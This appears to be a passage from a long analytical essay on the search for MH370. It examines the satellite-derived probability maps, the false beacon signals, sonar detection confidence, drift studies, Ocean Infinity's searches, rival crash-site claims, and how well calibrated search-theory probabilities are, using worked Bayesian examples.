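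The 60 out of 60 result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ten tests of each flight share the same route and, as the team acknowledges, their results are strongly correlated. If all 60 tests were independent and each region had exactly an 85 percent chance of containing the aircraft, the chance of all 60 positions falling inside would be only about 1 in 17,000. If each of the six flights counts as one independent test, the chance is 38 percent. The tests are good evidence that the method isn't badly overconfident, but they don't show that the 85 percent region for MH370 had at least an 85 percent chance of containing the aircraft.

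Three of the six flights were also among the 20 the team had used to estimate measurement errors, so the tests were not entirely independent of the model. The method did worst on a flight to Amsterdam that made a large S-shaped detour near the end of the period tested.

In another check, the team started the simulation at 17:01, before MH370 turned back, and left out the radar data. The distribution still included the main search area but spread farther north. When the team gave more weight to simulated flights that passed near the 18:02 radar position, the result was again close to the original. This check was useful because the aircraft had made sharper turns in that first hour than on any of the six test flights.

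None of these tests covered the descent. The team left out the start and end of each test flight and predicted where the aircraft was in the air, so the tests provide no evidence of how far from the seventh arc MH370 hit the water.

### How far from the arc?

Davey and colleagues spread the end of each simulated flight over the surrounding sea to turn positions in the air into possible locations on the seabed. Flight simulators had shown that an uncontrolled 777 would very probably hit the water within 15 nautical miles of where its descent began, but nobody knew where that was. On the ATSB's advice, the team kept the probability density constant within 15 nautical miles of the aircraft's simulated position at 00:19, then let it fall off as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 nautical miles.

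This allows for longer descents than the figure of 15 miles suggests, because there is more sea at greater distances. If the curve gives the probability per square mile, as the team's description implies, more than half of the impacts are over 20 nautical miles from the arc. FlightGlobal described the wreck as most likely within 20 nautical miles on either side of the arc. The ATSB's web page *The Seventh Arc* says the aircraft was unlikely to be more than 27.5 nautical miles west of the arc or 25 miles east. Both put much more of the probability near the arc than the published curve does, which matters when ships search only a narrow band.

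The frequencies of the last two messages, at 00:19:29 and 00:19:37, could be used to check the descent. The team discarded them in 2015 because the terminal had just restarted, and its frequency drifts while it warms up. Holland (2017), a member of the team, returned to them in *MH370 Burst Frequency Offset Analysis and Implications on Descent Rate at End-of-Flight*, using tests of how terminals of this type behave after a power cut to estimate the most that warming up could have changed the frequency.

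In level flight to the south, the frequency offset should have been about 260 Hz, but both values were much lower. Near the seventh arc, each 100 feet per minute of descent lowers the offset by about 1.7 Hz, so a drop of 100 Hz would mean a descent of nearly 6,000 feet per minute. After allowing for warming up and for the largest errors seen on earlier flights, Holland concluded that the aircraft was descending rapidly and at an increasing rate.

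This is the best evidence for a narrow band, because an aircraft in a steepening dive will normally hit the water soon. It also makes it very unlikely that the aircraft was already in a long glide at 00:19. But the two messages are only eight seconds apart, and they don't show whether anyone was at the controls or whether the aircraft later leveled out and flew farther.

### What the map assumes

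The satellite data give the aircraft's distance from the satellite at each handshake to within a few kilometers, and they leave little doubt that the aircraft turned south before 18:39. The rest of the map depends on assumptions, and if any one of them is wrong, the wreck could be outside the search area.

| Assumption | What depends on it | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The radar track up to 18:02 was MH370 | Where the simulated flights start | The search area grows, mainly to the north |
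| Timing and frequency errors were like those on earlier flights | The arcs and the turn south | The arcs move, or other routes become possible |
| The autopilot flew the aircraft, at Mach 0.73 to 0.84 and with few turns | Where it crossed the seventh arc | The wreck may be elsewhere along the arc, farther north if the average speed was lower |
| The log-on at 00:19 followed fuel exhaustion | The seventh arc as the end of powered flight | The aircraft may have flown well beyond the arc |
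| Nobody controlled the aircraft after that | The width of the band | The wreck may be 100 nautical miles or more from the arc |

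## What have the empty searches for MH370 shown?

Malaysia's transport ministry confirmed on 7 December 2026 that the seabed search for MH370 had resumed the day before, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia confirms resumption of search for MH370 wreckage* (2026). By then, sonar searches had covered nearly 250,000 square kilometers, counting some places twice, without finding the wreck.

| Search | Sensors | Area (km²) | Stated detection confidence |
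|---|---|---|---|
| Beacons, April 2014 | Hydrophones on ships, cables and buoys | | none given |
| Check of the beacon signals, April–May 2014 | Sonar on an underwater vehicle | 860 | none given |
| Australian-led search, October 2014–January 2017 | Towed sonar and an underwater vehicle | 120,000 | over 95% on most of the seabed |
| Ocean Infinity, early 2018 | Underwater vehicles | about 120,000 | none given |
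| Ocean Infinity, March 2025 and December 2025–January 2026 | Underwater vehicles | 7,571 | none given |
| Ocean Infinity, from 6 December 2026 | Underwater vehicles | 7,429 planned | none given |

### The April signals

The beacons on MH370's flight recorders should have pulsed at 37.5 kHz. In April 2014 investigators thought the aircraft had crossed the seventh arc between about 20 and 26 degrees south, so ships listened there. Three of them reported signals within days, according to ATSB's *The Operational Search for MH370* (2017).

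The British ship HMS Echo reported a possible beacon signal on 2 April and traced it to its own sonar a day later. On 4 April the crew of a Chinese ship, Haixun 01, lowered a hydrophone from a rescue boat and heard pulses at the right frequency and rate for 15 minutes. But the water was about 4,500 meters deep, and the hydrophone had a practical range of about 2,000 meters. HMS Echo and a submarine went there and heard nothing.

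The third ship, the Australian Ocean Shield, was towing a U.S. Navy hydrophone deep underwater. On 5 April its operators picked up a signal at about 33 kHz that lasted for 2 hours and 20 minutes, and by 10 April they had logged four more at scattered places. Specialists found that the signals didn't match the beacon's normal output, although some thought a damaged beacon might produce them. An underwater vehicle then made 30 dives to look for wreckage near where the signals were detected. By 28 May it had searched 860 square kilometers and found none.

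The towed hydrophone carried its own small test beacon. The operating company examined the equipment afterward and found that a faulty cable could switch this beacon on and shift its frequency from 37.5 to 33 kHz, so the crew had probably been hearing their own equipment.

The searchers had good evidence against the signals before the dives began. A beacon on the seabed stays where it is, so the crew should have heard it again when they came back, but they towed the hydrophone over the site of the first signal twice more and heard nothing. If each pass had a 0.9 chance of detecting a working beacon, two silent passes cut the odds on a real beacon by a factor of 100, unless its battery had died between passes. The searchers spent about six weeks on this false clue, whereas the Scorpion's searchers had given too little weight to a real one in 1968. Checking the signals was still understandable,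 because the beacons' batteries were running down and the searchers had no other leads.

The lack of beacon signals from everywhere else is very weak evidence that the aircraft is not there. Later analysis moved the likely crossing point to between 33 and 39 degrees south, more than 700 km away, where no ship had listened for beacons.

### How good was the sonar?

From October 2014, ships towed sonar over the seabed farther south. Most used side-looking sonar, which covered a strip two kilometers wide on each pass. One system used synthetic aperture sonar, which combines successive pulses into a sharper image. The ATSB required every system to be able to detect an object of two cubic meters, about the size of one of the aircraft's engines. It expected the debris to cover at least 100 by 100 meters, and very probably more than 200 by 200, based on earlier crashes.

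One pass of the towed sonar gave good data on about 96 percent of the seabed. Another 2 percent was difficult ground, such as rock fields, where debris would be harder to pick out. The last 2 percent produced no usable data, because the vehicle had to climb over a ridge, a slope hid the ground behind it or the equipment failed. The ATSB rated the chance of detecting the debris at over 95 percent on good ground, a nominal 70 percent on difficult ground and zero in the gaps. The average, weighted by area, is about 93 percent.

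An underwater vehicle then went back to fill gaps. In December 2016 the ATSB reported that in the main zone, between 36 and 39.3 degrees south, gaps large enough to hold a debris field made up only 0.2 percent of the seabed and difficult ground 1 percent. On these ratings, a wreck in that zone had up to about a 5.4 percent chance of escaping detection. Gaps and difficult ground account for only 0.5 percentage points of that. Almost all the rest comes from the good ground, where the "over 95 percent" chance of detection is a judgment.

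Sonar tests and finds during the search support that judgment. Every sonar system had to find targets on a test range, though in only 650 meters of water. Analysts marked 661 objects or odd features in the images, and the searchers looked more closely at 82 of them and found four shipwrecks. The first wreck was scattered over about 300 by 250 meters, much like an aircraft's debris, so a ship towed the sonar over it four more times at different heights to see what would show up. Like the oil drums in the Air France search, these finds make a broken or badly adjusted sonar unlikely, but they don't give a miss rate.

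The ATSB's 95 percent is the chance of detecting the debris if it was in the area searched. One news report, *MH370 crash site could be north of search area, officials say*, misreported it as a likelihood of more than 95 percent that the aircraft was not in that area. Calculating that likelihood also requires the coverage, which the ATSB put at more than 85 percent of the most probable flight paths. With coverage of 0.85 and a detection probability of 0.95, the search had a 19 percent chance of finding nothing. After it found nothing, the chance that the wreck was in the searched area was 0.85 × 0.05 / 0.1925, or 22 percent, and the chance that it was somewhere else was 78 percent.

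### The 2016 review

In November 2016, with the search nearly finished, the ATSB held a three-day meeting in Canberra with specialists in satellite data, aircraft, sonar and ocean currents. They made four changes to the probability map that Davey and colleagues had built from the satellite data.

They began by removing from the map the seabed that ships had already searched, according to the ATSB's report on the meeting. Taken literally, this assumes a detection probability of 1 and would discard the 22 percent just calculated. But the analysts built their confidence in each area into the map, according to the bureau's 2017 report, so the removal may have been only partial. The removal left two patches of probability, one north and one south of the main zone.

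The empty search also changed the weights on the autopilot modes, just as the empty sweep of cell A shifted weight from the fire to the storm. The satellite data had favored two of the five modes, and flights in those two mostly ended in the south, where the ships had searched most thoroughly. Suppose, for illustration, that these two modes started with 60 percent of the weight, and that the search had a 90 percent chance of finding the wreck if one of them was right and a 50 percent chance otherwise. Finding nothing would cut their share to 23 percent. Experienced 777 pilots also said that crews usually fly in one of two modes, one of which led to endpoints farther north.

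Next, the group narrowed the band to 25 nautical miles on each side of the arc. The frequencies of the last two messages pointed to a steep dive, and new simulations put the impact within 15 nautical miles of the arc. A piece of wing flap that had washed up in Tanzania had probably been retracted when it broke off, which suggests that nobody had set the aircraft up for a landing on water. More than half of the possible impacts on the 2015 map were over 20 nautical miles from the arc, while 99 percent of those on the new map were within 25.

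This strongly affected where people looked next. When searchers find nothing near the arc, the probability removed from the searched area can move farther along the arc or farther away from it. Once the band extended only 25 nautical miles on each side of the arc, nearly all of that probability had to move along the arc.

The last change was to multiply the map by how well a crash at each latitude explained the drift of the debris. This nearly wiped out the southern patch, leaving an area of about 25,000 square kilometers between roughly 33 and 36 degrees south. Ships had already searched there in the first year, but only out to between 10 and 21 nautical miles from the arc, so much of the new area lay on either side of the strip they had covered. The group concluded that searching the new area would exhaust all the prospective areas.

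The Strategist, an Australian policy site, reported that mathematicians put the chance of finding the aircraft there at 85 percent or more, and the search cost at about $50 million. But in July the three governments paying for the search had agreed to stop at 120,000 square kilometers unless new evidence pointed to a specific location. *New MH370 search area not specific enough, says Minister* (Creedy, 2016) reported that Australia's transport minister didn't think the new area met that condition. The governments suspended the search on 17 January 2017.

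Requiring a specific location was an odd test, because a probability map almost never produces one. The 25,000 square kilometers were also much more specific than the 120,000 that the governments had just paid to search. The governments could have more easily defended a refusal based on cost or on doubt about the 85 percent.

### What the debris says about latitude

The first piece of wreckage turned up in July 2015 on the island of Réunion, more than 500 days after the crash. It was a flaperon, a moving part from the back edge of the wing. By October 2017 investigators had linked about 20 pieces to the aircraft, all from the western Indian Ocean and the coast of Africa.

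Australia's science agency, CSIRO, put replicas of the parts in the sea next to drifting buoys to measure how the wind pushed them. Its oceanographers then released simulated debris along the arc, from 22 to 45 degrees south, and compared where it went with what people had and had not found. According to the ATSB's summary, the best match was near 35 degrees south, for these reasons:

- From south of 39 degrees, more debris should have reached Australia than Africa, and nobody found any in Australia.
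- From north of 32 degrees, debris should have reached Africa before December 2015, and aircraft should have spotted it during the surface search of March and April 2014.
- From around 35 degrees, the flaperon could have reached Réunion in July 2015.

The argument about Australia is good, because volunteers reported 387 clean-ups on the coast of Western Australia in the 13 months after the crash and removed over 17 tons of rubbish, and none of it came from MH370. The argument about the surface search is weaker. The Air France searchers took six days to find debris in a far smaller area, and aircraft didn't start searching the southern Indian Ocean until ten days after MH370 was lost. The lack of early finds in Africa depends on how many people were looking, and before July 2015 nobody there had much reason to look.

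CSIRO later tested a real 777 flaperon, cut down to match the damaged one. It drifted at an angle to the wind, which made the July arrival on Réunion much easier to explain. In the resulting report, which the ATSB published in April 2017, CSIRO's oceanographers said they were "even more confident" that the aircraft was in the 25,000-square-kilometer area. The third report, *The search for MH370 and ocean surface drift* (Griffin and Oke, 2017), started from four French satellite images taken two weeks after the crash. Australian government analysts had counted at least 70 objects in the images and judged 12 probably man-made. If any were from the aircraft, the most likely crash site was 35.6°S, 92.8°E.

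Ships searched that area in 2018 and found nothing. This counts against the CSIRO work less than it might seem, because its oceanographers used "near 35°S" to mean within half a degree, or 30 nautical miles. Drift over 500 days can hardly show whether debris started 10 or 60 nautical miles from the arc. The conclusion that the aircraft was within 25 nautical miles of the arc came from the analysis of the dive, and the flaperon test did not check it.

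Other drift studies give different latitudes. In *Markov-chain-inspired search for MH370* (2019), Miron, Beron-Vera and colleagues put the crash near 25 degrees south. They divided the Indian Ocean into boxes a quarter of a degree wide and used decades of buoy tracks to count how often a buoy in one box had moved to each other box five days later. (In a Markov chain, the next step depends only on the present position.) They counted separately for different seasons because the monsoon reverses the currents. Then, for each box on the arc, they calculated the chance that a piece starting there would reach a given beach at the right time, and multiplied the chances for eight pieces of debris.

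The best fit to all eight pieces was 31 degrees south, a compromise between some that pointed to about 36 degrees and others that pointed to about 25. Miron and colleagues preferred the northern group because the most probable routes to the beaches all began far north, at about 16 degrees, and because one real buoy that was near 25 degrees south around the time of the crash arrived near Réunion in July 2015, when the flaperon did. They then left out the pieces that pointed south and got a 95 percent interval from 17 to 33 degrees, which excludes CSIRO's 35.

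I don't expect searchers to drop CSIRO's estimate for this one, and the study gives some of the reasons. Old buoy tracks may not capture the currents of 2014 to 2016, and buoys don't drift quite like pieces of aircraft.

CSIRO estimated the currents from satellite measurements and tested a real aircraft part. Miron and colleagues also did not use the absence of debris on Australian beaches as evidence. Leaving out the southern pieces of debris widened the interval from about 12 degrees of latitude to 16.

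Other studies disagree just as much about where the plane crashed. *Further MH370 Drift Analysis Casts Added Doubt on Current Search Area* (Wise, 2016) listed three analyses that traced the debris to outside the zone that ships were then searching. *Crash Site of Malaysian Airlines Flight MH370*, from the U.S. ocean agency NOAA, placed the official search area inside a zone of high probability. Miron and colleagues cite a 2018 estimate of 28 to 30 degrees south. The debris makes a crash in the southern Indian Ocean almost certain and a crash south of 39 degrees unlikely, but it doesn't establish the latitude.

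### Ocean Infinity

In early 2018 Ocean Infinity, a marine robotics company, took up the search with a fleet of underwater vehicles, starting with the 25,000 square kilometers from the 2016 review. *Ocean Infinity Further Expands MH370 Search Area* (Wise, 2018) reports that Australia's position had been that it could offer no rationale for searching elsewhere if the aircraft was not there. The company continued north anyway. The search ended in May 2018 after covering about 120,000 square kilometers, from 36 to 24.7 degrees south and out to 25 to 32 nautical miles from the arc, according to *The Search for MH370 Continues into 2026* (2026), an article on independent analyst Victor Iannello's site.

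*Ocean Infinity Proposes New Search for MH370* describes the company's 2024 plan to search between about 33 and 36 degrees south, out to 45 nautical miles on each side of the arc, and to fill in places where earlier data were poor or missing. Malaysia signed a contract in March 2025 for a search of 15,000 square kilometers. Bernama's *New Search For MH370 In Indian Ocean Yields No Clues* (2026) reports the official result that searchers covered 7,571 square kilometers in 28 days, over two phases, the second of which ended on 23 January 2026. Even with interruptions for bad weather, they averaged 270 square kilometers a day, more than twice the pace of the 2010 Air France search.

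The ship then left for other work. In June 2026 Malaysia extended the contract by a year so the company could finish the search. ABC News' *Malaysia extends search for MH370 for another year, keeping families’ hopes alive* (2026) reported that Malaysia will pay $70 million if the company finds the wreck and nothing if it doesn't. The ministry has allowed 60 days at sea for the remaining 7,429 square kilometers, which would take about 28 days to search at the earlier pace.

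Ocean Infinity's *Conclusion of the search for Malaysian Airlines flight MH370* (2026) states "with confidence that it isn't where we looked" but gives no detection probability. The contract gives the company a strong reason to look carefully, which is some reassurance but doesn't replace a figure. The company's total of more than 140,000 square kilometers since 2018 is about 12,000 more than the sum of the two published areas. Rounding may explain part of the difference, and Bernama mentions extra surveys before the contract was signed. The vehic, positions for 2025 on Iannello's site had to be inferred from the track of their ship. Anyone outside the company who wants to update a map therefore has to guess both the coverage and the detection probability.

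### Rival locations

Independent analysts have influenced where the ships searched. Iannello and three others reconstructed the flight in 2020 and put the aircraft on the arc at 34.23°S, 93.78°E. In *Improved Drift Model and Search Recommendations for MH370* (2023), Iannello and the engineer Bobby Ulich got 34.0°S from a drift model and took the agreement as support for both results. That support is limited because the 2020 study had already used drift analysis. Iannello also identified a steep slope 33 km south of the 2020 position, which the towed sonar had missed and Ocean Infinity seemed to have only partly scanned in 2018. The ship's track suggests that the company covered both the position and the slope in 2025. *Ocean Infinity resumes its search for MH370* lists another proposal, by Jean-Luc Marchand and Patrick Blelly, at 35.7°S, 93°E, about 20 km from CSIRO's favored spot.

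The best-known rival claim comes from Richard Godfrey, a British aerospace engineer who also worked on the 2020 study. Radio amateurs around the world exchange weak test signals and log their strength in a public database called WSPR (Weak Signal Propagation Reporter). Godfrey argues that an aircraft crossing the path of such a signal disturbs it, and that old records therefore show where MH370 flew. His proposed crash site was inside the area that the Australian-led search had covered, so it could easily be checked against the existing sonar images. In ATSB's *MH370 data review joint statement* (2022), the bureau and Australia's geological agency reported that they had re-examined the images and thought it highly unlikely that the reviewed area contained an aircraft debris field.

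The physics is a bigger problem for the claim. If an aircraft halfway along a 10,000 km radio path scatters as much as a 1,000-square-meter target, then by the standard radar equation the scattered signal reaching the receiver is about 80 billion times weaker than the direct one. The database records signal strength in whole decibels, and the aircraft's effect would be a tiny fraction of one. Ordinary changes in the upper atmosphere shift these signals by many decibels, so anyone who searches the records for anomalies will find many, with or without an aircraft.

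### Why has nobody found it?

There are four main explanations, and each puts the wreck in a different place.

| Explanation | Where the wreck would be | Main evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The sonar passed over it, or it is in a gap | In the searched area, probably on steep or rocky ground | High detection ratings and repeat searches of difficult ground |
| Someone glided the aircraft after the fuel ran out | At a likely latitude, but up to 100 nautical miles or more from the arc | The steep dive at the last contact |
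| The flight path didn't fit the model | Close to the arc, but north of 24.7 or south of 39.3 degrees south | Debris drift |
| Investigators misread the satellite data | Possibly far from the arc | Tests on flights with known positions |

The glide is the most disputed. Scientists at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group calculated that the aircraft was descending at 2,900 to 15,200 feet per minute when it sent the first of its last two messages, and at 13,800 to 25,300 feet per minute eight seconds later. The ATSB concluded that this ruled out a glide meant to extend the aircraft's range. *Man-Made Objects Detected on Seabed Are Possibly from MH370*, also from Iannello's site, points out that a pilot could have pulled out of the dive and then glided. The satellite data don't exclude this, but it requires someone to dive, or lose control, and then recover.

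There is one piece of evidence that somebody might have been flying. Investigators recovered fragments of a session from 2 February 2014 on the captain's home flight simulator. In them, a simulated aircraft flies up the Strait of Malacca, turns left, and runs out of fuel over the southern Indian Ocean. The ATSB thought this similar enough to MH370's flight to consider what a glide or a controlled landing on water would mean for the search. But the simulated flight was longer than MH370's fuel allowed, and its track didn't fit the satellite data.

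The empty searches can change how likely each of these explanations seems. The starting weights below are illustrative and represent the views of someone who knows about the satellite data, the dive and the debris, but not about any search of the seabed.

| | Weight before | Chance that the searches to January 2026 find nothing | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the arc, in the area since searched | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.048 | 0.21 |
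| Glide | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.064 | 0.28 |
| Elsewhere along the arc | 0.08 | 1 | 0.080 | 0.34 |
| Satellite data misread | 0.04 | 1 | 0.040 | 0.17 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.232 | 1 |

The first row covers the standard account, which can still be true only if the sonar missed the wreck. The glide gets 0.80 because some glides would have ended inside the searched area.

With these weights, the explanation that began as the most probable has fallen from 80 percent to 21 percent, and none now has more than about a third of the probability. "Elsewhere along the arc" is still twice as probable as "satellite data misread," because ships haven't searched the places where either would put the wreck. A glide is now the obvious answer only to someone who already thought it fairly likely or has other evidence for it.

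The result also depends heavily on the 0.06 chance of a miss, which is a guess based on the ATSB's ratings. If the chance was only 0.01, the first row ends at 4 percent. If it was 0.12, perhaps because the wreck is on a slope where every sonar does badly, the first row ends at 34 percent and is tied for first or ahead. Nobody has measured this chance, but whether the next ship should go back over old ground, as Godfrey wants, or search new ground depends on it.

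### How much has been ruled out

The ATSB estimated that the wreck could be anywhere in about 1.2 million square kilometers, allowing for every possible flight path and glide. Ships have searched roughly a fifth of that area. This was by far the most promising part, and under the illustrative weights the searches had a 77 percent chance of finding the aircraft. Searches with those odds fail about one time in four, so the failure doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake.

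The searches have made the places they covered much less likely to hold the wreck. The chance of missing it in a searched place was 0.06, so each of those places is now about one-seventeenth as probable as it was, relative to unsearched places. The searches have been much less useful for working out where the wreck is, because the probability they removed is now spread thinly over a far larger area.

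The search that began on 6 December will test only some of the remaining explanations. If it follows the 2024 proposal, it will cover places up to 45 nautical miles from the arc and gaps in the earlier data, so it could find the aircraft if it glided a short distance or if earlier searches missed the wreck. If a glide was equally likely to end at any distance between 25 and 100 nautical miles from the arc, only about a quarter of glides would have ended within 45. An empty result would therefore leave most of the possible glides untested and slightly raise the chance that the aircraft is elsewhere along the arc, where no search is planned.

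## How accurate are the probabilities that searchers use?

Most of the probabilities used in the searches for the Scorpion, Air France 447 and MH370 were somebody's judgment. The usual test of such numbers is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. If analysts draw 95 percent zones for a hundred wrecks, about 95 should lie inside them. If only 70 do, the analysts are overconfident, and if all hundred do, the zones are larger than they need to be.

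A single search is weak evidence of how accurate an analyst's probabilities are. Finding the wreck inside a 95 percent zone barely distinguishes a good analyst from an overconfident one whose 95 percent zones contain the wreck only 70 percent of the time. A miss is stronger evidence, because it is six times as likely for the overconfident analyst (30 percent against 5). The drift group's 95 percent rectangle missed Air France 447 in 2010, which is a fair reason to distrust the group's error estimate, though not proof that it was wrong.

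The Scorpion's near-exact map isn't evidence of calibration either. If the most probable cell on a map has a probability of 10 percent, the object should be in that cell one time in ten. If it were there every time, the analyst's probabilities would be far too low.

Much of what people know about the famous searches comes from analysts who took part in them. Stone worked on the searches for the Scorpion and Air France 447, and Samuelson's profile of him adds the SS Central America, which sank in 1857 and which searchers found in the late 1980s with the help of a map from Metron. Welsh praises the collection containing the Air France paper for "gathering and promoting highly successful applications of Statistics."

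Suppose analysts had given three such searches a 90 percent chance of success each. The chance of all three succeeding would be 73 percent if the analysts were right, and 22 percent if the true chance for each search was 60 percent. Three successes would therefore be mild evidence for 90 percent over 60, but only if somebody had picked the searches before knowing how they would end. If people write up searches because they succeeded, the list will contain three successes whether the true chance was 90 percent or 30.

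### Where lost people turn up

Searches for lost hikers are a much better test, because there are thousands of them and most succeed. The standard map comes from a handbook by Robert Koester, who sorted past cases into categories and recorded how far each person was found from the starting point of the search. For hikers in temperate mountains, searchers found a quarter within 0.7 km, half within 1.9 km, three-quarters within 3.6 km and 95 percent within 11.3 km. A planner draws circles at these four distances from the starting point.

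Sava, Twardy and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating Lost Person Behavior Models*, tested the circles on 376 past searches, 199 of them from Yosemite National Park, 89 from New York and 88 from Arizona. For each case they made a map 25 km square and ranked every point on it by probability per unit of area. They then worked out r, the share of the map that ranked above the place where searchers had found the person, counting ties as half. The score is

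R = (0.5 − r) / 0.5

A perfect map scores 1, and a random one scores 0 on average. They also scored a map based on how many watersheds away the person was, since ridges are barriers to walkers, and a third map that combines the other two. The last column below is calculated from the scores, assuming that searchers start with the map's most probable areas and never miss anyone.

| Map | Average score | Share of the map searched before reaching the person |
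|---|---|---|
| Distance circles | 0.78 | 11% |
| Watersheds | 0.61 | 19% |
| Both combined | 0.81 | 10% |

Searchers going in random order would cover half the map on average before finding the target, so even four circles that ignore the terrain greatly reduce the area they have to search. The small gain from the combined map is less certain. Sava and colleagues seem to have taken its probabilities from mostly the same cases they scored it on, which tends to inflate a map's score. The circles also scored noticeably lower in Arizona, at 0.63.

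The score measures only whether a map puts places in the right order. If a planner relabeled the circles as 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent, the score would not change, because the rings would stay in the same order. Sava and colleagues also counted how many people were found in each ring, for 355 cases, which allows a direct check of calibration.

| Stated share inside the circle | Actual share |
|---|---|
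| 25% | 29% |
| 50% | 53% |
| 75% | 69% |
| 95% | 91% |

The agreement is good, but the 95 percent circle is somewhat too small. Searchers found 33 people outside it, while the handbook's figures imply about 18. A gap that large would very rarely occur by chance.

The real figures are probably somewhat worse. The test cases come from the same international database as the handbook's distances, so some of them may have been used to set the circles being tested. The counts also include only people who were found, and those who were never found are more likely to have been far away, outside the search area.

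### What searchers think they would have seen

The calculation also needs a detection probability, and estimates of it have a worse record than the maps. In 2003, Cooper, Frost and Robe reviewed the methods of land rescue teams in *Compatibility of Land SAR Procedures with Search Theory* and concluded that nobody seemed ever to have made a comprehensive attempt to apply search theory to them. The U.S. Coast Guard had been applying it at sea since the 1950s. Robe had run more than a dozen detection experiments for the Coast Guard and put tables of measured sweep widths into the national search manual. Land planners had no such tables, so many asked searchers how likely they would have been to see the missing person.

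The next year, Koester, Cooper and colleagues (2004), in *Sweep Width Estimation for Ground Search and Rescue*, tested how good those answers are. They laid out five courses, two to four kilometers long, in different kinds of terrain and placed adult-sized dummies at random distances to the side. Some dummies were orange and white, some blue and some green. 116 people walked the courses, each with a companion who recorded what the searcher saw. The searchers had an average of about nine years' experience in search and rescue.

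Each searcher also estimated the chance of detecting each kind of dummy. Koester and colleagues compared the estimates for the orange and white dummies and for the blue ones with the share that each searcher found. Searchers overestimated by more than 10 percentage points in 48 percent of cases and underestimated by more than 10 in 30 percent. The other 22 percent of estimates were within 10 points. The average error was 23 points for the orange and white dummies and 25 for the blue. Searchers who gave higher estimates did slightly worse, if anything, and experience made no real difference. Some rescue teams halve the estimates of inexperienced searchers, but that doesn't help when so many estimates are already too low.

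Part of this error is due to chance, because most courses had only 10 to 18 dummies of each of these two kinds. If a searcher passed 14 dummies and knew that they had exactly a 60 percent chance of detecting each one, the share they found would still be within 10 points of 60 percent only 57 percent of the time, and would be off by about 10 points on average. The searchers' actual estimates were far less accurate than this, though, and Koester and colleagues may well be right that they were little better than random guesses.

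They recommend calculating the detection probability from a measured sweep width and the random-search curve, 1 − e^(−WL/A). The calculation compares with the results on one of the two Virginia courses as follows.

| Dummy | Calculated | Actually found |
|---|---|---|
| Orange and white | 50% | 62% |
| Blue | 40% | 54% |
| Green | 38% | 29% |

The errors are between 9 and 14 points, about half those of the searchers' own estimates. But the sweep widths came from the same course, so this was an easy test. A planner on a real search has to use a sweep width measured somewhere else, and sweep widths vary a lot. For the blue dummy, the sweep width was 106 meters in a bare Virginia forest in March and 32 meters in dense forest in Washington State. Koester and colleagues give the example of four searchers who walk a total of 4 km in a quarter of a square kilometer. Their detection probability is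 82 percent with the Virginia figure and 40 percent with the Washington figure.

Koester, Chiacchia and colleagues later developed a shortcut from ten such experiments in *Use of the visual range of detection to estimate effective sweep width*. The planner measures on the spot how far away an object is visible, then estimates the sweep width by multiplying that distance by 1.8 if the object is conspicuous, 1.6 if it is less conspicuous or 1.1 if it is hard to see. They wanted more experiments for the last two multipliers.

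One orange and white dummy on the Virginia course stood 48 meters from the track, partly hidden by leaves. None of the 31 searchers saw it, although it was visible along 50 meters of the walk and obvious to anyone who knew it was there. If each searcher had independently had the average 62 percent chance of detecting it, all 31 would have missed it about once in ten trillion times. The misses had a shared cause, as they do when searchers listen for a dead beacon.

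### A comparison with manual planning

The probabilities might help searchers find more even if they aren't calibrated. Stone told Samuelson about a comparison from the 1970s. The U.S. Navy's underwater listening system would pick up a Soviet missile submarine, and an aircraft would then drop a field of floating sonar devices to find it again. Stone and colleagues had written a program to plan these flights. For a while the Navy used both the program and the old manual method, and the chance of detection was "about twice as high" with the program.

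This is better evidence than a list of successes because it includes a comparison and counts the failures. But it is a recollection from more than thirty years later by someone who helped build the program, and the interview doesn't include the number of flights. If crews tended to use the program when the first contact was fresh, some of the difference would have come from easier searches.

The comparison depends on the order in which the program ranks places, so it doesn't test calibration. A program that put the right places first could double the detections even if every probability it gave was twice as high as it should be. Similarly, the hikers' circles would keep their score under any labels that preserved the order.

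### Can a single wreck have a probability?

Bernard Koopman, who founded search theory, objected to the use of subjective probabilities. Stone, who reported this to Samuelson, replied that the theory is hard to apply without them. Samuelson thinks it looks impossible, since searchers almost by definition lack data on where the object might be.

The interview doesn't give Koopman's reasons, but the traditional objection is that a probability is a frequency over many repetitions. People can toss a coin repeatedly and count the heads, but the Scorpion sank only once, so nobody can count how often it ends up in each cell. Hong (2023), in *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan*, accepts this premise and reaches the same conclusion as Stone, that there is no true probability map because the loss never recurs under the same conditions, and the searchers have to supply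 one.

Welsh thinks a Bayesian analysis suits the problem but is not persuaded by the argument from uniqueness. Welsh argues that imagined repetitions are just as imaginary for common events as for rare ones. Welsh also argues that the Air France team can't have thought the crash was entirely unlike any other, because it used nine earlier accidents to build its prior. Stone replies in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (Stone, 2014) that having this data did not mean the team could have produced the map without subjective probabilities.

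Stone is right on that point. The nine accidents gave a spread of distances, but somebody still had to decide that they resembled this one and how much weight they deserved. The hikers' circles also require judgment, though less, because a planner has to decide which category the missing person belongs to. Because each wreck is unique, one probability for one wreck can't be checked. But if an analyst states probabilities for fifty different wrecks and people keep the records, anyone can test those subjective probabilities by comparing them with the results.

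Welsh's more serious criticism is about the inputs to the calculation. People often recommend Bayesian analysis because it carries uncertainty through to the answer correctly, but it does this only for the uncertainties that the analysts include. Welsh asks whether the Air France team included its uncertainty about the scenario weights or treated them as fixed.

Uncertainty about the weights matters less than it seems to. In the earlier example, the fire account had a weight of 0.6 and the storm account 0.4. If the analyst hesitated between 0.4 and 0.8 for the fire account, the average would still be 0.6, so the mixed map would be the same both before and after an empty search. The uncertainty does matter to anyone deciding how far to trust the map, since cell A would have a prior of 0.40 with the lower weight and 0.60 with the higher one.

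Leaving an uncertainty out altogether does more damage, and this nearly happened with the currents in the Air France search. Stone writes that Metron used the drift group's best estimate of the currents, although other estimates were also reasonable, and had to add the random errors itself. These "uncertainties in the uncertainties" would have made the team reluctant to rely on drift alone. That concern did not come from a formula, which supports Welsh's view that the people using the tool deserve the credit.

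Stone also points out that the drift group's rectangle lay in a very improbable part of Metron's own drift map, which in retrospect would have made a pretty good prior by itself. But this judgment concerns only one map and was made after the wreck had been found. Before then, the team had little confidence in the map.

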